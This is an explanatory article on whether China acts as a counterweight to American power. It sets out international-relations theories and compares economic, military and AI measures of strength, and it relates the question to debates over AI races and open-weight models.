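# China as a counterweight to American power, and what that means for attitudes toward AI development

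## What the claim says and the terms it uses

China's role as a counterweight to American power has long been a subject of international politics, and in recent years it has also become part of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). A counterweight is a state whose power or conduct limits what the dominant state can do, or makes doing it harder or riskier. If China keeps the United States in check, Washington must take Chinese factories, missiles, markets or diplomacy into account before it acts. The two countries are also the leading developers of AI, so the claim bears on how fast each should build it. Some people conclude that the United States must race to stay ahead. Others welcome Chinese AI as a check on American companies and the American government, and still others want the two rivals to agree on common limits.

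Much of the argument depends on the word "multipolar". Polarity is the number of first-rank states in the international system. In the introduction to the Munich Security Conference's yearly report, Bunde and Eisentraut (2025) call a system with one such state unipolar and a system with two bipolar. A multipolar system has more than two, usually at least four or five. The Cold War was bipolar by this definition, and the years after the Soviet collapse were unipolar.

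Officials in several capitals now say that those unipolar years are over or ending. On January 30, 2025, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told an interviewer that unipolarity had been "an anomaly" produced by the end of the Cold War, and that the world had returned to having several great powers. He named China and "to some extent Russia". On February 14, 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the Munich conference that "we live in a multipolar world". In the same speech, *Joining Hands to Set the Ship of History on the Right Course* (2026), he also called China and Europe indispensable poles. In late September 2026, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, described countries outside the US–China rivalry as looking for new partners while the US and China deal with each other, according to Prokerala's *World moving towards multipolarity*. By November he was making a prediction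 that Hindustan Times headlined *New world order will be more multipolar and transactional* (2026).

They do not mean the same thing. Rubio was describing a distribution of power, which he treated as a return to normal. Beijing uses the word to make a demand about rights. President Xi Jinping spoke on September 1, 2026, at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a China-led group of Eurasian states that includes Russia, India and Iran. According to the official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the "SCO Plus" Meeting* (2026), he called for an "equal and orderly" multipolar world, with equal rights for countries of every size and a larger voice for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. This is hard to reconcile with the scholars' definition of a multipolar world as one where a handful of states count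 for far more than the rest. Russia does not promise such equality. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* (2025) describes Moscow's vision as a world of "civilizational states", each with smaller countries in its sphere of influence, including Ukraine in Russia's case. It also notes that many in the West see Beijing's talk of multipolarity as cover for competition with Washington.

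The American position also contains a tension. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, welcomed Rubio's remark but noted that he had not mentioned giving up primacy, the strategy of staying far ahead of every rival. Sixteen months later, Rubio (2026), in *Statement before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, called the United States "the most powerful country on Earth" and said that it should lead the world. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) rejects global domination as an American aim but calls for strengthening American "preeminence". Strictly speaking, these statements are compatible, since one power can be the strongest of several. But Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026), in *The Unipolar Delusion*, argue that Washington has changed its vocabulary but still acts as if no rival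 could exploit its mistakes. If they are right, we can infer little about whether China restrains American policy from an American official's use of the word "multipolar".

### Three separate claims

People who call China a counterweight often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The descriptive claim is that China does restrain the United States, meaning that Washington would have done something, or done it with less harm to itself, if China had been weaker. Neither Chinese strength nor Chinese protests are enough to establish this. China did not prevent the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Gvalia and Lebanidze argue, though, that the war pulled American missile defenses from South Korea to the Gulf and used up cruise missiles earmarked for the Pacific, which are serious losses mainly because the United States also has to deter China. The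 war counts as a failure of the counterweight if "restrain" means "stop", but it can count as a modest success if the word also covers making American actions more harmful to the United States.

The evaluative claim is that such restraint is a good thing. The Munich Security Conference describes a hopeful view of multipolarity, with more inclusive global governance and "greater constraints on Washington", and a gloomy one, with more disorder and conflict and less cooperation. Its survey found that people in the G7, the group of large rich democracies, were on the whole less optimistic about a more multipolar world than people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa. Prashad (2026), writing from the left in *The World Order Beyond Polarity*, offers partial support, arguing that Washington's relative decline creates "vital geopolitical openings" but that new centers of power do not by themselves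 break up the corporate monopolies that shape international finance. The White House itself accepts the principle behind the evaluative claim, at least for other countries. Its strategy commits the United States to preventing the rise of any country strong enough to endanger American interests, and officials in Beijing or Brasília could apply the same reasoning to the United States.

A person can accept either claim without the other. An American hawk may believe that China restrains the United States and regret it, while a critic of American power may want a counterweight but doubt that China is strong enough to be one.

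The third claim is that people who believe China restrains the United States, or who are glad that it does, think differently about AI from people who do not. Because this claim is about people's attitudes, it could be true even if China restrained no one. The direction of the effect is unclear. A person impressed by Chinese power might want the United States to build AI faster, or might conclude that neither side can outrun the other and that they should negotiate. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who already distrusts American technology companies may like the idea of a Chinese check on them for that reason.

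Political speech tends to combine descriptions, evaluations and policies, though a listener can accept any one of them and reject the others. In the official summary of Xi's September statement, the trend toward multipolarity is "irreversible" (a description), the right kind of multipolarity is just (an evaluation), and countries should bridge the "AI divides" so that all of them benefit (a policy on AI).

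### Terms from international politics

Hegemony is the position of a state so much stronger than others that it can largely set the rules of international politics. The dollar's international role is one example. Some of the 11 members of BRICS, a group that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, want to depend less on the dollar, but Bunde and Eisentraut note that the group's own development bank still operates mainly in dollars.

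A state is balancing when it builds up its own power, or allies with others, to check a stronger state. The European coalitions against Napoleon balanced by alliance, while China's military build-up is the usual present-day example of a state relying on its own strength. Soft balancing has the same aim but uses diplomacy, economic policy and institutions instead of arms or military alliances. Much of what *America, China and the Evolving New World Order* (Yu, 2026) describes could count as soft balancing, since Beijing is creating institutions, setting technological standards and building trade and financial networks rather than copying the American system of military alliances.

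A state is a counterweight if it restrains a stronger state. Balancing is the attempt to do so, and a state can balance for decades without succeeding. China could be a counterweight to the United States without balancing against it, for instance because American firms would lose too much if they lost the Chinese market.

Hedging means keeping ties with both rival powers to avoid depending on either. India is the standard example. In 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi signed a declaration with Xi and Vladimir Putin that condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran, while Indian officials kept negotiating a trade deal with Washington. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) describes India's aim as a worldview that is "non-Western but not explicitly anti-Western". As chair of BRICS, India therefore played down proposals to move away from the dollar.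 America's allies may hedge too. Semafor reported in February 2025 that the Munich report saw Washington as having become "a risk to be hedged against". So a government that buys from China or attends its summits has not necessarily taken China's side, and counting such governments as part of a Chinese counterweight overestimates that counterweight.

### Terms from AI, and where the two countries stand

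A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, as Anthropic's Fable 5 was when it came out in June 2026. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are available for anyone to download, run and adapt. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, in January 2025. Open weights matter for power because users who have downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its maker or its maker's government later decides, while users of a closed model can lose access. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, as Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) recounts.

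An AI race is competition in which each side speeds up AI development for fear that the other will get ahead. An American company would be racing if it cut short its safety tests because it expected a Chinese competitor to release first. Two countries that both spend heavily on AI are not necessarily racing, because they may have other reasons, such as economic growth. Al Majalla cites the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, who objects to the picture of an arms race because competition in AI need not be zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. People who study China's policies disagree about whether it is racing at all.

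As of December 2026, the strongest models come from American companies, especially Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. Chinese developers have had less money and poorer access to advanced chips. Al Majalla describes them as concentrating on efficient research and low prices, which has won them users among China's trade partners in Africa and Asia.

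### Other candidates, and why China gets the attention

Russia, the European Union and India are other possible counterweights. Russia has a nuclear arsenal on a par with the American one and has shown in Ukraine that it will use force to change the European order. But its economy is much smaller, and some of the scholars whom Bunde and Eisentraut review class it as a regional power. The European Union is wealthy enough, and its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, has called Europe "a great power if we act together". Acting together would be hard for a union with deep internal divisions that has long relied on the United States for its security. India may later become a first-rank power, but by Bunde and Eisentraut's figures, China now spends more than three times as much on defense and produces more than four times as much at market exchange rates.

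Then there are groups of middle powers, states below the first rank that still have influence in their region or in a particular field. The most prominent group that includes them is BRICS, which also includes China and Russia and has trouble acting together. Chatham House reports that its founders disagree about its purpose, with Brazil and India seeing it mainly as an economic venture and China and Russia as a geopolitical one. Some members, such as Iran and the United Arab Emirates, also have sharp disputes with each other. In AI, some middle powers are funding "sovereign" systems, which are built or run at home. Al Majalla expects these to give them some bargaining power with Washington and Beijing but not independence. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates still need American chips despite all their planned spending.

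China gets most of the attention because it is the only country that comes near the United States in both economic and military strength. Some scholars argue that it is already a stronger challenger in almost every dimension than the Soviet Union was at its peak. American military planners measure themselves against it, and it is the only other country whose AI models come close to the frontier. Public opinion is more divided. In a survey of eleven countries for the Munich conference in November 2024, about a third of respondents thought the United States was still the dominant superpower, another third thought it dominated together with China, and about a quarter thought other powers could have a strong and independent influence.

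### What each kind of evidence can contribute

For the descriptive claim, theories of balancing predict when a weaker state will restrain a stronger one, but they cannot establish that China meets the conditions. Measurements of economies, armed forces and AI models show what China could do. Scholars who think the world is still unipolar complain, with some justice, that talk of multipolarity relies too much on "potential rather than realized power". Case studies address the claim more directly because they compare what Washington did with what it would probably have done otherwise, but their findings may depend on who picked the cases. Figures on the spread of Chinese models show whether users have a real alternative to American suppliers, but not whether Washington behaves differently as a result.

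No measurement can settle the evaluative claim, because people disagree about what they want from world politics. Political arguments at least make those disagreements explicit. Formal models of AI races help answer the narrower question of whether a close rival makes developers more or less careful. The answer depends on the models' stated assumptions about payoffs, risks and what each side knows, and can reverse if those assumptions change.

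Surveys are the most direct evidence on attitudes. An ordinary survey can show that people who see China as a useful check on American power also favor, say, a treaty on AI, but it cannot show that one belief produced the other. To test that, researchers need to give randomly chosen groups different information about China and compare their answers. Studies of rhetoric record what politicians, companies and newspapers say about an AI race, which may differ a good deal from what their audiences believe. Governments' votes, export rules and negotiations are useful evidence because governments may have to give something up when they act. But a government may back an AI agreement for reasons unrelated to its view of American power, and researchers cannot determine its reasons from its vote alone.

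## Theories of whether rivals restrain a dominant state

Scholars of international politics have long argued over whether a state as powerful as the United States will meet effective resistance, and from where. Some think other states will eventually build up enough power to check it. Others think a large enough lead discourages anyone from trying. A third view is that the leader loses influence mainly when the smaller states it supplies with loans, arms or protection find another supplier. China is the most likely counterweight in some theories, while in others its growth alarms its neighbors so much that they move closer to Washington.

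### Balance of power

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave balance of power theory its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed that states want to survive and that no world government exists to protect them from one another. A weak state therefore cannot count on a strong one's good behavior, because nobody can enforce it and the strong state's intentions may change. The safest response is to narrow the gap by arming or finding allies. Waltz concluded that when one state gets far ahead, others tend to bring power back into balance, even if none of them aims for balance.

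Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) applied this reasoning to the United States after the Soviet collapse. He called unipolarity the least durable arrangement of power because dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because even a restrained one leaves weaker states worried about what it will do next.

He also explained why a rival might make American policy more careful. A country facing a serious threat has to fit its policy to that threat, while a country facing none can follow its domestic politics. His example was Bosnia, where he thought Washington acted only after Senator Robert Dole moved to make the war an election issue. He saw NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe as another result of this freedom, and warned that it would push Russia toward China.

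Waltz expected China to become a great power "even without trying very hard" if it stayed united and competently governed. Its economy was then growing at 7 to 9 percent a year, fast enough to double in eight to ten years. China did not need to match American forces to deter them. It had five to seven missiles that could reach almost any American target, and Waltz doubted that the United States would attack if a few surviving missiles might destroy Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego. By this reasoning, China was already a counterweight in 2000 in that it could deter an attack on itself, but it could do little about American conduct elsewhere.

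These predictions have a mixed record. China did rise, but Waltz also expected Japan to become a great power and eventually to build nuclear weapons, which it has not done. He admitted that his theory could not predict when a new balance would form. This makes the theory hard to test, since its defenders can respond to any absence of balancing by saying it will come later.

### Balance of threat

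Stephen Walt, who had studied under Waltz, argued that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), he reasoned that a state allied with the dominant power has to trust in that power's continued goodwill, so it is safer to join partners that cannot easily dominate their allies. A new member also has more influence on the weaker side. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he supported the argument about threats with evidence from Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. In his account, the level of threat depends on four things: a state's total resources, its distance, its ability to attack, and how aggressive other states believe its intentions to be.

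The idea that states ally against the greatest threat explains the Cold War better than Waltz's theory that they ally against the strongest power. The United States was the stronger superpower, so Waltz's theory suggests that the other industrial countries should have leaned toward Moscow. Most allied with Washington instead, because Soviet armies were closer and seemed more likely to attack.

In Asia, the four components conflict. The United States has more total power than China, but it is an ocean away from Japan, India, Vietnam and the Philippines, all of which have territorial disputes with China. As Chinese forces grow, these countries have more reason to work with Washington, and their help adds to American power. American conduct could reverse this effect. President Trump's demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an ally, should make the United States look more threatening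 by Walt's standard. The main difficulty with the theory is that researchers can seldom observe intentions directly and may infer them from the alliances they are trying to explain.

### A lead too large to balance

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance could last. Balancing against a leading state is a demanding joint effort, and each potential partner would prefer that others carry the burden. The larger the leader's advantage, the more partners a coalition needs and the more easily the leader can punish the first to join. Once that advantage is large enough, second-rank states do better by going along with the leader. Alliances also pool strength less efficiently than a single government can.

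Geography strengthens the argument. The great coalitions of the past opposed France, Germany and the Soviet Union, which were land powers with strong neighbors. The United States has oceans on both sides, while any country that tries to catch up with it will frighten its own neighbors first. A Chinese build-up against the United States should therefore lead Japan and India to arm against China. Wohlforth thought the main danger to American dominance was American withdrawal from world affairs.

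His argument depends on the size of the American lead, so a rising China could make balancing feasible without proving him wrong about the 1990s. Scholars disagree about how large the lead remains. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), still considered the world unipolar, while Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply on the Cato Institute's site, said unipolarity was over.

### Hegemonic stability and power transition

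Other theorists focused on what a dominant state provides. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that a stable world economy needs one country willing to keep its market open in a slump, keep lending abroad, and supply cash in a financial panic. He thought no country did this in the 1930s because Britain no longer could and the United States was unwilling. Other countries have little reason to step in, because they benefit from stability whether or not they help pay for it. If Kindleberger is right, China could weaken the United States without improving anyone's position, unless it also took over some of these tasks.

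Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), explained how such an order breaks down. The dominant state writes rules that suit it. Over time the cost of upholding them rises, technology spreads, and other countries grow faster, until the distribution of power no longer matches the distribution of benefits. A rising state will try to change the rules once it expects to gain more than it would lose by trying. Gilpin thought major wars had usually settled these conflicts. Nexon, Cooley and Andersen, in *Goods Substitution and the Logics of International Order Transformation*, point out that a declining leader can also respond peacefully, by negotiating new rules or pulling back from a region, as Britain did in North America when the United States was rising.

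A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He pictured states as a pyramid, with the dominant power at the top and most of the other strong states content with its rules. In his view, countries rise mainly through industrialization, which rivals can do little to prevent. War becomes likely when a large state dissatisfied with the rules draws level with the leader, because each can then hope to win. Organski and Jacek Kugler later found that such overtaking preceded the great wars they studied but did not always lead to one.

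The theory implies that the danger between the United States and China is greatest when their power is nearly equal, and that it depends heavily on whether China accepts the existing order. According to Nexon and colleagues, a dissatisfied state may want more territory, markets or status under existing rules, may object to the rules themselves, or may want to change both the rules and its share of these goods. Xi's call for an "equal and orderly" multipolar world is a complaint about the rules, but it does not show how much he would risk to change them.

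### Soft balancing and its critics

In 2004–05 the United States accounted for more than 47 percent of the world's military spending, yet no military alliance had formed against it. In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), Paul argued that states had balanced against earlier dominant powers because they feared losing their independence. China, Russia and France did not expect the United States to conquer them, partly because they had nuclear weapons. They did worry about American interventions elsewhere, but opposed them through soft balancing rather than a military alliance. In *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), Pape wrote that such measures "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. He warned that they could develop into military balancing if Washington kept using force on its own.

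The standard example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. France, Germany, Russia and China denied the United States the UN Security Council's approval, but it invaded anyway. At most, their opposition made the war harder to justify and its burden harder to share with partners.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, doubted that even this was balancing. A government may obstruct Washington to make money, to deal with a security problem in its own region, to please its voters, or because it thinks a particular American policy is foolish. These motives have little to do with American power in general. They therefore proposed looking at what governments will give up. A state that is balancing should accept losses elsewhere to take steps that actually constrain the United States.

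The partnership between Russia and China did poorly by this test. Their 2001 treaty had no mutual defense clause. Their joint forum, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, often issued declarations about a multipolar world, but both governments supported the American campaign in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Russia sold China weapons mainly because its shrinking arms industry needed customers, though the sales did shift some military power away from the United States. These findings are two decades old, and both governments have since become much more willing to accept bad relations with Washington, but the test is still a good way to judge what they do now.

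The criticism is mostly about motives, and a state can act as a counterweight without intending to balance American power. Motives still help predict how long opposition will last, because opposition to a particular policy should end with that policy, while opposition to American power should continue under any president.

Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, reply that soft balancing is more than everyday friction because it is a concerted effort to blunt a threatening policy and make it look illegitimate. They concede that scholars have not drawn the line clearly. Their best evidence that the method can work comes from Friedman and Long's *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, which studies how Latin American governments promoted international norms against military intervention between 1898 and 1936. American policy on intervention then changed markedly, and the change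 lasted from the 1930s into the 1950s. The Latin American states achieved this without a rival superpower to turn to. Similar efforts through the League of Nations failed against Japan, Germany and Italy in the 1930s, so success probably depends on whether the stronger state cares about its reputation.

Governments can also try to become less dependent on the United States without opposing it. Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) calls this "leash-slipping" and treats it as a form of balancing that could end unipolarity even if no anti-American alliance forms.

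### Goods substitution

Nexon and colleagues combine several of these ideas by treating international politics partly as a market. They define a "good" as anything beneficial that states can exchange, including loans, weapons, military protection and diplomatic status. Goods substitution is when a state changes how it obtains a good, by finding another supplier, producing the good itself or sharing production with others.

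They sort goods by two properties: whether a supplier can exclude someone from the benefit, and whether one user's consumption leaves less for others.

- Private goods have both properties. A shipment of arms to one country goes to that country and no other.
- Club goods are open only to members, but one member's use does not, at least in principle, reduce what the others get. NATO's promise of mutual defense is an example.
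- Common-pool goods are open to everyone but run down with use, like fish in the open sea.
- Public goods are open to everyone and do not run down. When a navy suppresses piracy, every merchant ship benefits.

A supplier can bargain only with goods it can withhold. The United States can threaten to cut off a country's military aid, but it can hardly threaten to make the sea lanes unsafe for that country alone. Most of the cases that Nexon and colleagues discuss therefore involve private or club goods, which a supplier can deny to particular countries.

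The number of possible suppliers matters as much. Nexon and colleagues call a good "specific" when few can provide it. Gibraltar, at the entrance to the Mediterranean, was highly specific because there was only one. Oil is less specific because many countries have it. In a unipolar world, only one state can offer a fully credible promise of military protection, but as new great powers emerge, more states can offer one. China may be the hard-to-replace supplier of other goods, such as rare earths.

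A dominant state has a "patronage monopoly" when it and its allies are the only realistic source of what other states need. It can then attach conditions to its help, such as access for its troops, economic reforms or support at the United Nations. A second supplier weakens that position even if no state switches, because other states can now credibly threaten to leave.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the United States provides a smaller state with a security service worth 100. If the smaller state has no alternative, Washington can demand concessions worth up to 100, because the state is still better off accepting than going without. Now suppose China offers a similar service worth 70, with no conditions. If Washington demands 40, the smaller state keeps only 60 by staying and would get 70 by switching. Washington can therefore demand at most 30, which leaves the smaller state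 with the same 70 that China offers. China's offer can reduce the smaller state's concessions by as much as 70, even if the state never accepts it.

The result also depends on what China asks for in return. If China asks the smaller state for concessions worth 20, its offer is worth only 50 to that state, and Washington can demand concessions worth up to 50. If the two suppliers agree not to undercut each other, the smaller state may gain nothing. Washington and Moscow cooperated in this way, though imperfectly, to limit the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

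A state can gain leverage from a rival supplier without switching to it, so a count of completed switches would miss this effect. In 2009 the president of Kyrgyzstan, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, turned to Moscow for loans and aid while his government was bargaining over an American air base near the capital. Kyrgyzstan got higher payments from the United States and kept the base open until the lease ran out in 2014. In Colombia, a close American ally, the chapter that Nexon and colleagues summarize found little substitution of Chinese goods for American ones, but Colombian governments used the possibility to gain room to maneuver. By the same reasoning, a usable Chinese AI model may limit what an American supplier can demand.

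An alternative supplier has to be dependable, though, and it need not be a rival of the United States. In 2011 Egypt's government turned down loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and relied instead on money from Qatar, an American partner. After providing 5 billion dollars, Qatar said in 2013 that it would give no more unless Egypt reached an agreement with the IMF, and Egypt resumed negotiations. Later that year the military overthrew the government, and three other American partners, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, pledged 12 billion dollars, which strengthened the new government's bargaining position with the IMF.

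The theory explains a limited kind of restraint. An alternative supplier can reduce what Washington gets from a client, but it may not stop Washington from bombing a third country. Rulers may also benefit more than the people they rule. In Kazakhstan's 2019 election, the government invited observers from 22 organizations. The best-established one reported serious fraud, the others approved, and the incoming president dismissed the criticism as the view of one organization among many.

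### Whether a counterweight protects weaker states

Each theory explains why no military alliance formed against the United States in the 1990s. Waltz held that it was too early for one, Wohlforth that it would have been too great a burden, and Walt and Paul that it was unnecessary because most major powers did not feel threatened. China's rise is a better test of the theories. Japan and the Philippines have strengthened their military ties with the United States, which supports Walt and Wohlforth. If states simply balanced against the strongest power, both countries should have moved toward China. Waltz's defenders can reply that China's own military build-up is the balancing he predicted, since he never claimed that every state would take part.

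During the Cold War, the balance between the superpowers gave little protection to small states inside their spheres of influence, because each superpower was reluctant to fight over the other's sphere. Waltz thought that American conduct in Central America had shown little self-restraint where no other power stood in the way, but the United States helped to overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954 despite the existence of the Soviet Union. Likewise, American power did not stop the Soviet Union from invading Hungary in 1956. Rivalry could even give a superpower a new reason to intervene, which was to keep the other one out. The older European balance did not reliably protect weak states either. Paul notes that its great powers were occasionally willing to sacrifice smaller states such as Poland.

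Competition between suppliers can become dangerous, because a supplier that can no longer keep its clients by offering good terms may turn to force. In November 2013 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, dropped an agreement with the European Union, and in December Russia offered cheaper gas and promised to buy 15 billion dollars of Ukrainian government bonds. Protests drove him from office, and Russia annexed Crimea. Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands have done better, using their strategic positions to encourage competing offers. Nexon and colleagues report that such leverage is greatest when the client can easily change suppliers and the dominant state cannot easily find another client. Ukraine's experience suggests that the client also needs each supplier to be unable or unwilling to invade. A Chinese counterweight is thus likely to help a country in Africa or Latin America more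 than one on China's border.

### Whether two equal rivals are more dangerous than one leader

Waltz considered a world of two great powers the safest because each can concentrate on the other, neither depends much on allies who might desert it or drag it into a war, and miscalculation is less likely. He added that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious. Organski's theory implies that near-equality is dangerous because it gives a dissatisfied challenger a chance of winning. Wohlforth also preferred a single leader, because nobody would fight over first place when the winner was obvious.

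Scholars who disagree about whether a single dominant power brings peace are partly talking about different wars. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Nuno Monteiro argued that dominance had not been peaceful for the United States, which fought Iraq in 1991 and 2003, Serbia in 1999 and the Taliban in Afghanistan from 2001. Wars like these, against much weaker opponents, can happen while the great powers stay at peace with one another.

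The Cold War does not settle the question either. The superpowers never fought each other directly, which supports Waltz, but millions of people died in Korea, Vietnam and other wars in which the superpowers took opposite sides. Power transition theorists can add that the Soviet economy never caught up with the American one, so the Cold War did not test what happens when a challenger overtakes the leader. Most earlier cases predate nuclear weapons. A stronger China could plausibly make some American attacks on smaller states less likely while raising the chance of a war between two nuclear powers. Such a war would be far more destructive, and none of the theories gives a reliable estimate of either probability.

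| Theory | What one would observe if it were right |
|---|---|
| Balance of power | Major states arm or ally against the United States for as long as it is the strongest, even when it behaves well. |
| Balance of threat | China's neighbors move toward Washington as China arms, and away from it when Washington threatens them. |
| Stability of unipolarity | States do little balancing while the American lead is large, and more as it narrows. |
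| Hegemonic stability | Open trade and emergency lending falter if the United States stops supporting them and no other state takes over. |
| Power transition | The risk of war rises as a dissatisfied China nears parity, and is much lower if China accepts the rules. |
| Soft balancing | States accept losses to obstruct the United States on many issues, and do so less when it uses its power with restraint. |
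| Goods substitution | Smaller states get better terms from Washington once China makes a credible offer, even if they turn the offer down. |

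## Measurements of American and Chinese power, including AI

Wohlforth's argument and power transition theory both depend on how strong China is compared with the United States, but estimates vary widely. China has about a tenth of American power on one common measure and a third more than the United States on another.

### One pole, two or several

Brooks and Wohlforth consider the world still unipolar. They define power as resources, especially military and economic ones, rather than as the ability to get one's way. They accept that China has narrowed the economic gap, so they call the present system "partial unipolarity" rather than the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s. Their case rests mainly on technology and military reach. Among the world's 2,000 largest companies, American firms earned the largest share of profits in 74 percent of sectors and Chinese firms in 11 percent. In high-tech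 sectors, American firms took 53 percent of profits and Chinese firms 6 percent. In 2021 China received almost $12 billion for the use of its patents and other intellectual property, while the United States received $125 billion.

To measure military power, Brooks and Wohlforth compared American and Chinese stocks of 13 kinds of equipment that a country needs to control the air, the open sea and space, such as nuclear submarines, satellites and heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth as many as the United States in eight categories and more than a third as many in only two. It had 12 nuclear submarines, while the United States had 68, and the US Navy could track the Chinese ones in deep water because they were noisy.

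These are good measures of global reach, but profits and royalties reflect what companies earn rather than what a country can make. When an American company designs a product and has it assembled in China, much of the profit goes to the United States, but the factory is in China, where it could be useful in a long war. Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, notes that China produced about 30 percent of the world's manufacturing output in 2021, according to official Chinese statistics.

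Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, argues that Brooks and Wohlforth define a pole too strictly. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted as poles although each was far weaker than the strongest state of its time. In his view, a pole needs technology "good enough" to influence the major decisions of other powers and to fight well against them, and China has it. He adds that policymakers in Washington say they can no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and that they are recruiting India and Japan against China, which they would not need to do if the United States dominated alone.

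Brooks and Wohlforth reply that Ukraine, Iran and North Korea would also pass this test, which would make every period of history multipolar. They add that Washington met plenty of resistance in the 1990s, when everyone agreed that it was far ahead. But they accept Shifrinson's description of the limits on American power today and agree that these limits are tighter than in the 1990s. The two sides therefore disagree largely about what to call the situation. Whether China restrains the United States depends more on those limits than on the label.

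*Back to Bipolarity* (Lind 2024) uses history to estimate how strong a state must be to count as a great power. For each decade from 1820 to 1990, it compares the resources of the states that scholars broadly accept as great powers with those of the leading state. The median great power had 27 percent of the leader's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) and 48 percent of its military spending. Even the Soviet Union, which rivaled the United States for four decades, never had more than about 44 percent of American GDP.

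China easily meets the economic threshold for a great power. In 2023 its GDP was 130 percent of the American figure after adjustment for lower Chinese prices. Its military spending was 32 percent of the American figure, which is below the median for great powers but within what Lind calls the normal range, the middle half, from 23 to 105 percent. She found that India and Russia were close to the economic threshold but far below the military one, while Germany and Japan were rich enough but unlikely to arm on the necessary scale. She concluded that only the United States and China are great powers, and later repeated this conclusion in *The Multipolar Mirage* (Lind 2025).

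The reliability of Lind's threshold depends on the list of states it is based on. For 1950 to 1990, that list includes Britain, France, Germany and China, yet most scholars call the Cold War bipolar. A state can therefore pass her test without being a pole, so her case for bipolarity also depends on a wide gap between China and the third-ranked state. That gap has narrowed in military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), estimates that Russia spent $190 billion in 2025, which is 20 percent of the American figure and just below Lind's normal range.

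Analysts who see a multipolar world give more weight to countries below the United States and China. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) describes an "unbalanced multipolarity" in which two states lead but middle powers are gaining. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the State Department, argues that the European Union is a pole. In 2023 its GDP was $17.8 trillion, close to China's $19.4 trillion, and its members' combined defense spending was in the same range as China's. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that a pole must be able to use its resources in every field at any time, and that a union of independent governments cannot do this.

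*The Multipolar Delusion* (Mohan, 2026) uses the strictest definition of a pole: a state that can project military power worldwide, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the international system. Only the United States meets this definition. China lacks the bases and alliances, and few international transactions use its currency. But the definition is probably too strict, because it would probably exclude the Soviet Union as well, making the Cold War unipolar. The Soviet Union was never the world's industrial leader and did little to keep the world economy stable.

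The balance of power also depends on the region. The Lowy Institute's *Asia Has No Hegemon* calls Asia bipolar because only the United States has the power to challenge China there. Eurasia Group's *Bipolarity is Back* found that the military gap was too large to close worldwide, but that the two countries were moving toward parity in the Asia-Pacific. This matters for the counterweight claim because China could make an American intervention near Taiwan very dangerous without controlling the Atlantic.

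### How the choice of measure changes the answer

At market exchange rates, the American economy is worth about $30 trillion and the Chinese economy about two thirds as much. Economists also compare GDP at purchasing power parity, which values goods and services in both countries at the same prices, so that a haircut in Chengdu counts for as much as a similar one in Chicago. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* cites World Bank figures that put GDP on this basis at $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States.

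The market-rate figure is better for judging what China can buy abroad or offer as an alternative lender, because a foreign government that borrows from Beijing will spend the money at world prices. The purchasing-power figure is better for judging what China can produce at home with its own workers, including most of its warships and missiles.

Since 2020, China's GDP has fallen further behind America's at market exchange rates, while its lead at purchasing power parity has kept growing. Eurasia Group reported that China's GDP at market rates was 71 percent of the American level in 2020, and that many forecasters expected China to overtake the United States within two decades. The ratio has since fallen to about two thirds. Chinese output grew faster, but American prices rose more and the yuan lost value against the dollar. Statistics Times (2026), using International Monetary Fund forecasts,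 puts the United States ahead by $11.2 trillion in 2026 at market rates and China ahead by $11.7 trillion at purchasing power parity.

The United States leads more clearly in military spending. In 2025 it spent $954 billion and China spent an estimated $336 billion, according to SIPRI. China's spending was 35 percent of the American total, up from about 30 percent a year earlier. Roughly half of that change came from a fall in American spending, which Asia Pacific Defence Reporter attributes mainly to the lack of new financial military aid for Ukraine. That fall is weak evidence about American strength against China, and Congress has already approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

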